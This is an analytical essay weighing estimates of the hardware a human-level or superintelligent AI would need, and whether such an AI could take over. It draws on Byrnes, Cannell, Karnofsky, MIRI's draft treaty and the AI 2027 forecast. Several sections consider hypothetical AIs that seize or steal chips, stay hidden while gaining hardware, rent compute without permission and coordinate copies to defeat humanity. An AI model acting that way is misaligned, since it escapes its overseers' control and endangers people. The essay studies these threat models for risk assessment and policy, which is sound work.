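That is good evidence that an efficient learning method is physically possible, but weaker evidence that people will find one soon. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that it would take 5 to 25 years. One commenter on the essay questioned how simple the core is, and argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's method may combine, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers might find a few of them, build something fairly impressive, and then spend years on the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the parts could do only what language models can already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished.

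Byrnes compared finding the new method to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which carried a million-dollar prize and was still unproved when he wrote. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. In the same essay, Byrnes predicted that language models would remain research tools comparable to search engines and programming software. He thought existing human knowledge was a natural ceiling for them because they learn by imitating human text. With Alpöge's guidance, Claude went beyond existing knowledge in at least one part of mathematics. This makes it more likely that language models will themselves become superintelligent, on data-centre hardware, before anyone finds an alternative. An alternative may still exist, and models this capable might help to discover it.

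### Graphics chips and memory bandwidth

A second objection is that even if the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second, a graphics card could not do the same work. One reader of Byrnes's 2023 essay pointed out that these cards reach their rated speed only when multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers. Most pairs of neurons in the brain have no link, so a card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The reader put the real requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s. Memory speed would also be a problem, because a single mind running alone has to fetch about one byte for every operation, or 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes a second, so the job would take a hundred cards.

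A computer engineer made a similar point about memory capacity. He estimated that the arithmetic for a brain would need 17 H100s, but that storing the connections would take 68 terabytes, the combined memory of 850 H100s.

Both calculations assume that the computer copies the brain's wiring, but Byrnes denies that it has to. He cites GPT-3 as evidence that a compact program need not do more arithmetic than a brain. He estimates that one pass forward and back through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, and that the parts of the cortex that handle similar material use ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. His figure for GPT-3 looks low. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter, the pass would take about 10^12 FLOP, so the cortex would use only about three times as much. The reader also replied that the brain learns language from far less text, and that its many synapses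 may be what makes this possible. Because GPT-3 and the brain learn so differently, comparing them can't settle whether a program could match the brain with less arithmetic.

Running many copies together, as data centres do, would ease the bandwidth problem, but this might not work for the AI Byrnes has in mind. He thinks it would keep changing its parameters as it learned, so copies that had learned different things could no longer share all the parameters the chip reads.

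This is therefore a serious objection to the claim about a single gaming card, but it is much weaker evidence that the world lacks the hardware. Jacob Cannell, another critic Byrnes cites, thinks training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, again because of memory. Even 1,000 H100s would be one in 20,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

### A wasteful first version

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that inventors rarely begin with an efficient version. He expects a new kind of AI to work first on a very large cluster, perhaps with a thousand times as much training as a human gets in a lifetime. He argues that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

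Byrnes had already replied to an argument like this in 2023. He argued that researchers try far more ideas on small machines than on large ones, so a university group or a new company might well find the method first. It would then probably improve the program until it worked on the hardware it had. In the 2025 essay he adds that neuroscientists have written about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would help anyone who had understood the main idea but got stuck. He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work.

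In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes looks for support for this view in the history of large language models (LLMs). He argues that researchers came close to the best achievable efficiency soon after they adopted the present design, and that better learning methods have brought a gain of perhaps tenfold since 2018. He calls this weak evidence, says he is not an expert in the field, and wrote the piece quickly.

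Greenblatt's expectation seems more likely to be right, since early versions of most technologies are wasteful and the companies with the largest clusters are looking hard for better methods. But it matters more for where the first such AI would appear than for whether there is enough hardware. Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A thousand times that is 6 × 10^25, about an eighth of what Grok 4's training took. The world already has enough computing power for even a very wasteful first version of a brain-like AI, if anyone knew how to write it.

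### From human level to superintelligence

Byrnes's 2023 figures are for a single AI as able as von Neumann, which would not be a superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* describes several ways to go further, including a larger network, a higher speed, stronger curiosity, and many copies that share what they learn. Byrnes pictures a million fast, enlarged copies of von Neumann exchanging thoughts directly. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, a million ordinary copies running at human speed would need 100,000 H100e. Running 50 times faster, they would need 5 million H100e, which is far too much hardware for a basement and about as much as Anthropic probably has in total.

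A single, cleverer mind might need less. Byrnes thinks that training from scratch could use a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s could perform in a little over three weeks at their rated speed. Greenblatt estimates from the records of Go programs that training a strongly superhuman player takes 30 to 300 times as much computation as training one that matches a skilled human. If the same ratio held for general ability and is applied to Byrnes's figure, a superintelligence would need up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about one percent of the computation used to train Grok 4.

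Greenblatt expects slower progress in practice. He thinks that near the level of the best humans, ten times more computation will raise an AI's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations of the human range. At that rate, the climb he describes in Go would take nearly 40,000 times more computation, and the total would reach about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than Grok 4's. This estimate is guesswork, because it applies a rate from one range of ability to another. Still, it shows that Byrnes could be right about the hardware for a human-level AI even if only a few companies had enough computing power for a superintelligence of the same design.

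### What would follow for limits on chips

If an ordinary gaming PC can run a dangerous AI, governments cannot prevent one by watching large data centres. By January 2023 Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, apparently mostly to individuals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried to draft a treaty that takes some account of this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce very low limits on computing power.

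| Activity | Limit in the proposed treaty |
|---|---|
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | above 10^22 FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Any training run | banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips outside monitored facilities | at most 16 H100e and 1,280 gigabytes of memory in one cluster |

Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computation as the ban would allow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The memory limit would also cover some gaming hardware, since 54 networked RTX 4090s have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

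Scher and colleagues say they set these limits low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and guessing too high could be disastrous. The limits are therefore not an estimate of what a superintelligence needs. The website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares has a closely related draft, and its notes, *Article V Chip Consolidation*, explain the choice of 16 chips. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do a little training in secret, but reaching the banned amount would be impractical. Few private individuals own that many chips, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists.

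The drafters also admit that a lower limit would be very hard to enforce. Governments can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They might or might not find one with 1,000, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. Even so, the drafters think the limit might have to fall to eight chips. They want to track down existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not only on their share of the world's total.

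If Byrnes's figures are right, these limits would fail. Sixteen H100s could do the arithmetic for about 160 human-level AIs at once, or complete his 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training in about two weeks. The treaty would require the developer to report that training run, but nobody would be monitoring the machines. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, and he thinks tens of thousands of people and groups could do the training once the method was known. He also argues that some catastrophic acts, such as starting a new pandemic, depend on an AI's absolute ability, so bigger AIs controlled by responsible people might not prevent them.

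Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty's limits would fail if a new kind of AI needed far less hardware. Ordinary progress in training methods would also weaken the limits. They assume that the computing power needed to train an AI to a given ability falls threefold each year, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that it falls much faster. The treaty also mainly controls training. If somebody had already trained a dangerous AI, governments would have to control who ran it as well, which would require more intrusive inspections.

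For these reasons, the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Article VIII of the draft on the book's website covers research on training methods for consumer hardware and on any approach to AI beyond machine learning, the family of methods behind today's models. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce these rules through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

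Byrnes thinks this sort of control is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. The experiments that worry him are small, few of them look dangerous, and researchers publish them freely. Some of those researchers already present their alternatives to language models as safer, and he fears that campaigns against language models will help them. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before the courts struck down the restrictions.

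## The view that a takeover needs more hardware than people can build

Limits on small clusters would achieve nothing if a dangerous AI needs a very large one. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who runs a market for renting graphics chips, thinks that a superintelligence able to overpower humanity would need far more hardware than anyone could assemble quickly. He argued this in 2022 and 2023, largely in reply to Yudkowsky. The takeover he had in mind was one in which somebody trains an AI slightly more capable than people, and it repeatedly rewrites its own program, becomes more intelligent than all of humanity within days or hours, and kills everyone with microscopic machines it designed.

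Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, answers that such a leap would take an enormous gain in efficiency, little of which is available. He thinks the brain already computes about as efficiently as any practical machine could, so the AI would have no vastly better hardware to move to. Existing chips do worse than the brain because they are short of memory and bandwidth. Because intelligence comes from large amounts of training, each increase in intelligence takes a predictable and growing amount of computation.

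Cannell expects AIs to surpass humans, mainly by running faster on much more power, and thinks they could drive humanity to extinction by slowly outcompeting it in the economy. The claim that no AI could ever take over with hardware people can build is stronger than his.

### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

Cannell's argument about the brain starts from the physical law that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat. A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to 0 without keeping a record of what the cell held. The cell could have been in either of two states before the reset, but can be in only one after it. The number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain possible states, which they do by taking in heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum heat. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), a set of online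 notes, gives it as kT ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV). Physicists first measured heat this small more than 50 years after the prediction. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes how they used a laser to hold a tiny bead in one of two positions and tracked its movement between them. Today's computers use much more energy per operation. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 10^-12 joules for each operation, about 350 million times the limit for one bit, although each operation erases many bits.

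The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in theory use less energy. Cannell leaves such machines out because he expects them to be large, slow and easily disrupted by noise, and because hardly anyone is trying to build one. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) partly supports his decision, since Wolpert reports that today's statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

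Critics complained that readers would take Cannell's phrase "thermodynamic limits" to mean limits on every possible machine. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He thinks this narrower claim is enough, because Yudkowsky's scenario has an AI running on ordinary chips in the near future. He compares himself to a physicist checking whether a bomb test will set the atmosphere on fire, who doesn't have to prove that no future technology could.

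### How close the brain is to the limit

Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell rounds this to a million and tests it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each takes 10^-13 joules, or about 600,000 eV. A machine a million times more efficient would have to perform each operation with less than 1 eV, including reading a stored value, multiplying by it and writing a result. Cannell thinks no conventional machine could do this with so little energy.

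Cannell's reasons come from his earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency* (2022). A bit that uses only 0.02 electronvolts (eV) comes out wrong nearly half the time, and he estimates that a reliable one needs about 1 eV. Synapses also work with graded signals, and multiplying these as precisely as an 8-bit chip does takes many charged particles and thousands of eV in total. He also argues that sending a bit along a wire uses about 1 eV per nanometre. Adding these energy requirements together, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency for its size.

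DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes each of these energy requirements. A device can use a large amount of energy to hold a bit securely and recover most of that energy when erasing the bit, so only about 0.02 eV has to be lost. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers for as little as 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than the 6,000 eV in Cannell's estimate for graded signals. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so it need not use any energy, just as a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

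Cannell replied that real chips do lose all the energy that holds each bit. He also objected to DaemonicSigil's follow-up, *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit*, arguing that using little energy per bit on average doesn't show that a device can reliably erase one particular bit with that little energy. This second objection has some support from physics. In *Refining Landauer's Stack*, Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) found that reliable erasure takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum when the device's controls follow a sequence that is the same forwards and backwards in time. Other ways of controlling a device may need less.

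Cannell's figure for wires fared worse. It is about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre, or 10 with elaborate error correction, which is close to what real chips use. A forum member called spxtr checked it against a 100-metre coaxial cable. If one watt of signal enters the cable, 0.906 watts are lost as heat, and the remaining signal can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below Cannell's lower figure. Chips use more because of engineering constraints.

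In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes explains Cannell's mistake. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny cells, each of which loses energy copying the bit to the next. But on a short wire inside a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length almost simultaneously, so no such copying takes place.

The cable calculation was an entry in a prize contest on Cannell's claims, which Cannell helped to pay for. The organiser had found Cannell's view persuasive enough to give a talk on it, but ended up "much more skeptical", according to the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). He thought the model of wires was probably invalid, but still valued Cannell's account of the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy. Two physicists also differ on how efficient the brain is. Because the brain uses so much energy, Wolpert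 presumes that evolution has highly optimised its energy use. But Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) reports that Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit.

DaemonicSigil and Byrnes have the stronger argument about physics. Cannell's remaining claim is an engineering forecast that nobody will soon build a machine a million times more efficient than the brain. That forecast is quite plausible, but it isn't certain in the way a physical law is.

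It also leaves room for ordinary chips to improve. Cannell estimated that the chips of 2021 were 10 to 100 times less efficient than the best that conventional designs could reach. If efficiency kept improving at its recent pace of about 40 percent a year, chips would close that gap in 7 to 14 years, so his limit would begin to stop progress between 2028 and 2035.

### Memory, bandwidth and training

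Cannell's points about memory don't depend on how close the brain is to any limit. He thinks one graphics chip does enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at human speed but has less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. He suggests spreading the network over about 1,000 chips, which could run 1,000 copies of it at once on about a megawatt. Adding a million chips would allow many more copies but not make any of them think a thousand times faster.

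His 2023 figures imply a lower requirement of 100 chips, because they put the brain's memory at 10 terabytes and a chip's at 100 gigabytes. If Byrnes is right about memory, an AI needs far fewer chips than either estimate.

Cannell estimates that a chip performs about a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, while a synapse stores a value and computes with it in the same place. By his estimate, GPT-4's training used about as much arithmetic as a human brain does in 30 years, but fetched numbers from memory 10 to 1,000 times less often. He suggests this is one reason GPT-4 fell short of a person. Newer chips have larger memories and faster connections, which have eased the bandwidth shortage somewhat.

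Cannell estimated how quickly an AI could improve by retraining itself. He assumed that human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP to train and that each further level takes ten times as much as the one before. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million suitable chips. Together they could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a week. An AI that had seized all of them might rise three levels above human in that time if the low training estimate is right, but it would not reach even the first if the high one is.

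The same calculation is less reassuring with today's hardware. Fifty million H100e, the middle of the range for late 2026, could perform 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a week at their rated speed, which is enough for two levels above human at the high estimate. A company with a tenth of those chips could reach the first level in a week without seizing any hardware. If Byrnes is right that training a brain-like AI could take only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, even Cannell's low estimate is 50 times too high.

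The assumption that every level needs ten times more computation is about software, and Cannell calls his case on software "softer and less quantitative" than his case on hardware. He argues that evolution repeatedly produced similar brain designs over hundreds of millions of years, and that AI researchers then found much the same methods. He concludes that a drastically better design would be hard to find. He compares this to old games consoles, whose programmers soon got nearly everything they could out of each machine.

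One reader objected that if animal brains were also efficient, the same reasoning would imply that humans could never have pulled so far ahead of other animals. Cannell replies that people have ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and that they pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned. He thinks that could happen only once. But AIs can copy a trained mind exactly and share what it knows in ways that people cannot, which may be another advance of the same kind.

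### The 100-terawatt calculation

In a comment during the discussion of these essays, Cannell estimated the hardware a takeover would need. He assumed that an AI needs 10 chips and 10 kilowatts to match one person, and that a superintelligence would need the brainpower of 10 billion people to kill humanity. It would then need 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts (TW) of power, which he called impossible in the near term.

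Cannell was right about that. The world had bought roughly 50 million H100e by late 2026, so 100 billion chips would be 2,000 times that many. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, they would cost nearly 30 times the world's annual economic output. Cannell put the world's power production at under 5 TW. Even the 350 million H100e that might exist in 2030 would be less than half a percent of what his calculation requires.

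In the same comment, he explains why he cared so much about the brain's efficiency. If an AI could invent hardware a million times better, as he took Yudkowsky to believe, the requirement would fall to the equivalent of 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts. One large nuclear reactor could power ten such machines. Whether the project is impossible or modest would then depend on whether that millionfold gain exists and whether an AI could obtain it quickly.

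An AI with a better program could also need less hardware. Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per person is a tenth of an H100's computing power and a hundredth of what Cannell assumed. Ten billion human-equivalents would then need 1 billion H100s, about three times the stock projected for 2030. That many chips would still not be available for some years, but ordinary industrial growth might supply them.

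### Whether an AI must match all of humanity

The assumption of 10 billion human-equivalents matters even more than the number of chips for each. Cannell defended it by saying that anything able to clearly overpower humanity is, almost by definition, more intelligent than humanity, and that intelligence requires computation. He added that humanity has its own computers and AI systems to defend itself.

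A critic in the discussion replied that nobody he knew of would defend the need for a single system with the computation of 10 billion brains. He thought the number was at least 100,000 times too high and that even 10 million human-equivalents would probably be enough. Keeping Cannell's 10 chips and 10 kilowatts for each gives very different results:

| Human-equivalents | Chips | Power | For comparison |
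|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 100 TW | about 2,000 times the chips sold by late 2026 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 100 GW | about the total likely to have been sold by the end of 2027 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 1 GW | fewer than the 1.7 million H100e OpenAI used at the end of 2025 |

Ten million human-equivalents would need nearly all the world's chips at the end of 2027, but less than a third of the stock projected for 2030. There would also be enough power, since the IEA expects data centres to have 240 GW by the end of the decade and newer chips need less than the one kilowatt each that Cannell assumed. One company already has the hardware for 100,000 human-equivalents, if that many were enough for a takeover.

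Nobody has good evidence for any of the three numbers, but there are strong reasons to doubt the largest one. Most people spend their days stacking shelves, driving or resting. Few work on anything that would decide a struggle with an AI, and some are trying to defeat each other. One participant pointed out that large groups of people coordinate badly, so an AI that coordinated its copies better could match such a group with fewer copies.

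Byrnes went further and said that 5,000 brains would be enough. He noted that Hitler and Stalin each took control of a noticeable fraction of humanity with only one brain. The comparison is of limited help because both men ruled through millions of followers, who did most of the thinking involved. An AI would have to do that thinking itself unless it could recruit followers, in which case it might need much less hardware.

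Cannell explained that 10 billion was for a superintelligence with more total intellect than humanity, and that taking over the world "would probably require less". His 100-terawatt figure is therefore not an estimate of the hardware a takeover needs.

### Energy, money and a brain the size of a factory

Other critics accepted much of what Cannell said about efficiency but denied that it mattered. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that each AI would use about a kilowatt, roughly 100 times as much as a brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, replied that $2,000 a year for energy would be negligible for an AI that can do a person's work. Byrnes made the same point about a machine that used 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much as a brain. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the minimum wage in most rich countries.

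Cannell largely conceded this for the first human-level AIs. He said that chip production was a far tighter limit than energy in 2023, but that energy would become a serious constraint for a superintelligence. Judging by his numbers, chips would still cost more than electricity. For 10 million human-equivalents, 100 GW of electricity would cost about $90 billion a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The 100 million chips would cost around $3 trillion, about three years of the industry's present spending.

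Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked why efficiency should limit a machine that can be made bigger. He argued that a skull limits the size of a human brain, but a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". Cannell replied that AI was already that size. He said a typical one-gigawatt power plant could run about a million graphics chips, but a data centre with that many would cost over $100 billion, and Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 of its best chips a year. He doubted that the resulting model could disempower humanity, even with 100,000 copies running.

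Companies have since bought hardware on that scale, and no AI has taken over. This fits Cannell's doubt about what a million chips can do, but it's weak evidence. The models on those chips still do worse than ordinary professionals at much of what those professionals do, so we can infer little from them about what a better model could do with the same hardware.

Kokotajlo also questioned whether Cannell was measuring the right thing. He argued for measuring how good an AI is at research and at taking over the world for each dollar and chip it starts with. Aeroplanes probably use more energy than birds to carry a kilogram over a mile, yet they are far more useful in war and trade. Even assuming that training human-level AI takes at least 10^24 FLOP and that hardware stops improving, Kokotajlo expected better software to produce superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI.

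Cannell answered that performance per dollar depends on the physical efficiencies he had measured. That is partly true, since the cost of chips and power limits how much computation a dollar buys. But that cost doesn't determine how much useful work a program does with the computation, so his energy figures cannot rule out Kokotajlo's forecast.

### How fast an AI could add hardware

Cannell's best argument is that an AI would struggle to get many more chips quickly. New chips take months to make, so an AI that needed many more within days would have to buy, rent or steal existing ones. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he says, based on his knowledge of the rental business, that getting even ten times more this way is largely unrealistic. He estimated that only a tenth of the best chips were available to rent. Large data centres also watch their machines closely, so theft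 on that scale would be hard to hide.

The growth of the industry has not weakened this argument. A leading developer now has around a tenth of the world's chips, so an AI trained there could increase its hardware at most tenfold, even by seizing every other chip on Earth. Slow connections between data centres would make most of those chips hard to use for training. A thousandfold gain within a few weeks would therefore have to come mostly from software.

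Over several years, however, people may supply the hardware themselves. Cannell counted under a million suitable chips in the spring of 2023, and by late 2026 there were 40 to 60 million H100e. He expects AIs that seek power to act covertly, and he notes that they can be patient because they don't age. An AI that stayed hidden or useful during those years would have had access to a growing share of that hardware without stealing any.

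## The view that today's data centres can hold enough AI workers

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent and without stealing any chips. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), he considers an AI that can do everything a remote worker can do, and no more. He argues that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it. He thinks a population of that size could grow until it was able to defeat humanity.

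Many earlier arguments, including Bostrom's, relied on an AI with abilities far beyond any person's, such as the ability to invent weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky finds those arguments plausible but doesn't think he needs them. He asks readers to imagine a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He assumes, without arguing for it, that AIs would want to attack and would work together, and asks whether they could win.

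### Dividing training compute by running compute

Karnofsky takes his numbers from a framework that Cotra published in 2020 under the name "biological anchors". She estimated from the human brain how much running compute a human-level AI would need, and then how much training it would take. Karnofsky assumes that the AI arrives in about 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train and needs 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The rest is division:

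10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used to train the AI would therefore be enough to run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky points out that this is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies would also work day and night. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time workers.

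He treats this as a starting point. Copies that do skilled work can earn money to rent more chips, and copies that do research can find ways to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions.

Karnofsky chose his assumptions to describe an early arrival. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. He also assumes that training takes ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036, but this is only about the 30th percentile of what she thought might be necessary, even if AI can learn from short tasks with quick feedback. He says her central estimates would give an even larger population at a later date. Because each copy would then take ten times as much computing power to run, that is true only if training takes more than 10^31 FLOP.

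The result is so large because today's kind of AI learns slowly. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running, so Karnofsky's figures imply that an AI needs around 100 million years of practice to reach human level, compared with about 20 years for a person. If somebody found a method that learned as efficiently as people do, dividing the training compute by the compute needed to run one copy would give only a handful of copies. Byrnes's figures for a brain-like AI, 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run, give one copy for about six years. Such an AI could still spread to millions of copies, but it would need chips that people had bought for other purposes.

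Other people have made similar calculations. *Counting AGIs* (2024) quotes an estimate that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it at ten words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects the training clusters of about 2027 to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

### How Karnofsky's assumptions have aged

No known training run has come close to 10^30 FLOP. Grok 4's training used a two-thousandth of that. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in 2025, a training run would reach 10^30 FLOP in about 2030, six years before Karnofsky's date. The supply of chips makes this doubtful, because a company with a fifth of the 350 million H100e that might exist in 2030 would need more than a year to finish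 such a run at 40 percent utilization.

A human-level AI may need less training compute than Karnofsky allowed. In the AI 2027 scenario, Dean assumes that training the first superintelligence takes about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of Karnofsky's figure for human-level AI. Neither figure has been tested, because nobody has yet trained an AI that matches people at everything they do on a computer.

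Running AI models has turned out to take less computing power than Karnofsky assumed, at least for models below human level. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. It also estimates that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. At that speed, a copy of GPT-5 would need between 8 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky's 10^14.

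If a model took as much computation to train as Grok 4 and as much to run as GPT-5, dividing the first amount by the second, as Karnofsky does, would give 3 to 19 million copies for a year instead of 300 million. The real number would be lower, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic when running models than when training them. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models reach 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, compared with Dean's 40 percent for training. That would leave between 400,000 and 14 million copies. Karnofsky's argument would then hold only if a few million human-level AIs would be dangerous, or if they could multiply quickly.

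### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips that a newly invented AI could use at once. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg explained the idea in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If researchers know how to write a human-level AI but are waiting for faster computers, the first one will probably need one of the biggest machines in the world, and few copies can run until chips get cheaper. If the computers are ready but nobody knows how to write the program, chips keep getting cheaper during the wait, so whoever writes it can immediately run many copies. Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence*, giving an overhang as one reason AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it.

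In Karnofsky's version, a developer has an overhang as soon as training ends, even if it bought the chips only a few months earlier, because training a model takes so much more computing power than running it.

Few of those chips would be idle, since developers use them to serve customers, run experiments and train the next model. A company that replaces an old model can run the new one on the same machines. An AI acting without permission would find it harder to use them, because customers would complain if their service slowed down or stopped.

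Ten years ago, the world's computers could have run relatively few human-level minds, on most estimates of the brain's computation. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) put the combined speed of all the world's computers at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s or more. She collected estimates of the brain's computation ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. At the median, all the hardware on Earth could have run between a hundred and a thousand human-level minds. Grace noted that a company like Facebook could hire that many people for a few hundred million dollars a year.

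Grace assumed in most of her projections that the world's hardware would grow by 25 percent a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown much faster, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had a combined peak speed about a hundred times Grace's lower figure for all the world's computers combined. That would still be enough for only 20,000 minds at her median estimate of the computing power each mind needs.

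### A million fast copies in AI 2027

Dean's forecast, which is part of a scenario, describes an overhang inside a single company. At the end of 2027, the leading company has 15 to 20 million H100e and uses 6 percent of them, about a million, to run AI researchers. According to Dean's summary, these support a million superintelligent copies that think at 500 words a second, 50 times human speed, so each copy has about one H100e. The number of copies depends on the scenario's assumption of very rapid progress.

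Dean bases the calculation on memory and bandwidth. He imagines a chip, designed by the company for running models, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 200 times the bandwidth of an H100. In early 2027 the company's best model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. Dean sets aside some space for other uses, which leaves 11 terabytes for the copies' records of their own tasks, enough for 440 copies. To write one token for each copy, the chip must read 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand of these chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

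The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. If it spread the model over groups of ten chips and ran only ten copies on each group, the same thousand chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but together the copies would produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens.

By the last quarter of 2027 the company has 10,000 of the chips, and its best model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. The forecast is not quite consistent about the total output. Its summary gives a million copies at 500 words a second, but a later table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is less than half as much.

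Even the lower figures look optimistic, because Dean's calculation leaves out how much arithmetic the chips can do. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP for each token. At 500 words a second, or about 670 tokens, one copy would need 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is more than an H100 can perform even with 8-bit numbers. The combination in the table would fit only if the chips ran at about half their 8-bit peak. At the 5 to 30 percent of that peak that Epoch AI assumes, a million H100e would run 60,000 to 350,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. A smaller model or numbers with fewer bits would allow more copies. Even 100,000 copies at that speed would generate as many words as 5 million people think.

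Dean's company could run many more copies than it does. It limits them to 6 percent of its computing power because its human and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By late 2027 experiments take up 35 percent, and Dean thinks additional AI researchers would have too little left to work with. He also expects the company to run copies faster in 2028 rather than add more, because each extra copy adds less. The need to keep chips for experiments limits the number of copies in AI research and in other work that requires large experiments on chips. It would matter much less for breaking into computers or persuading officials.

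### Counts of models in use

In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares estimated that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. They gave no calculation and put little weight on the number, because they doubt that a running copy of an AI will ever be much like a person. Their main point was that they expect a million copies of an AI to be running soon after it becomes able enough for that many to take over.

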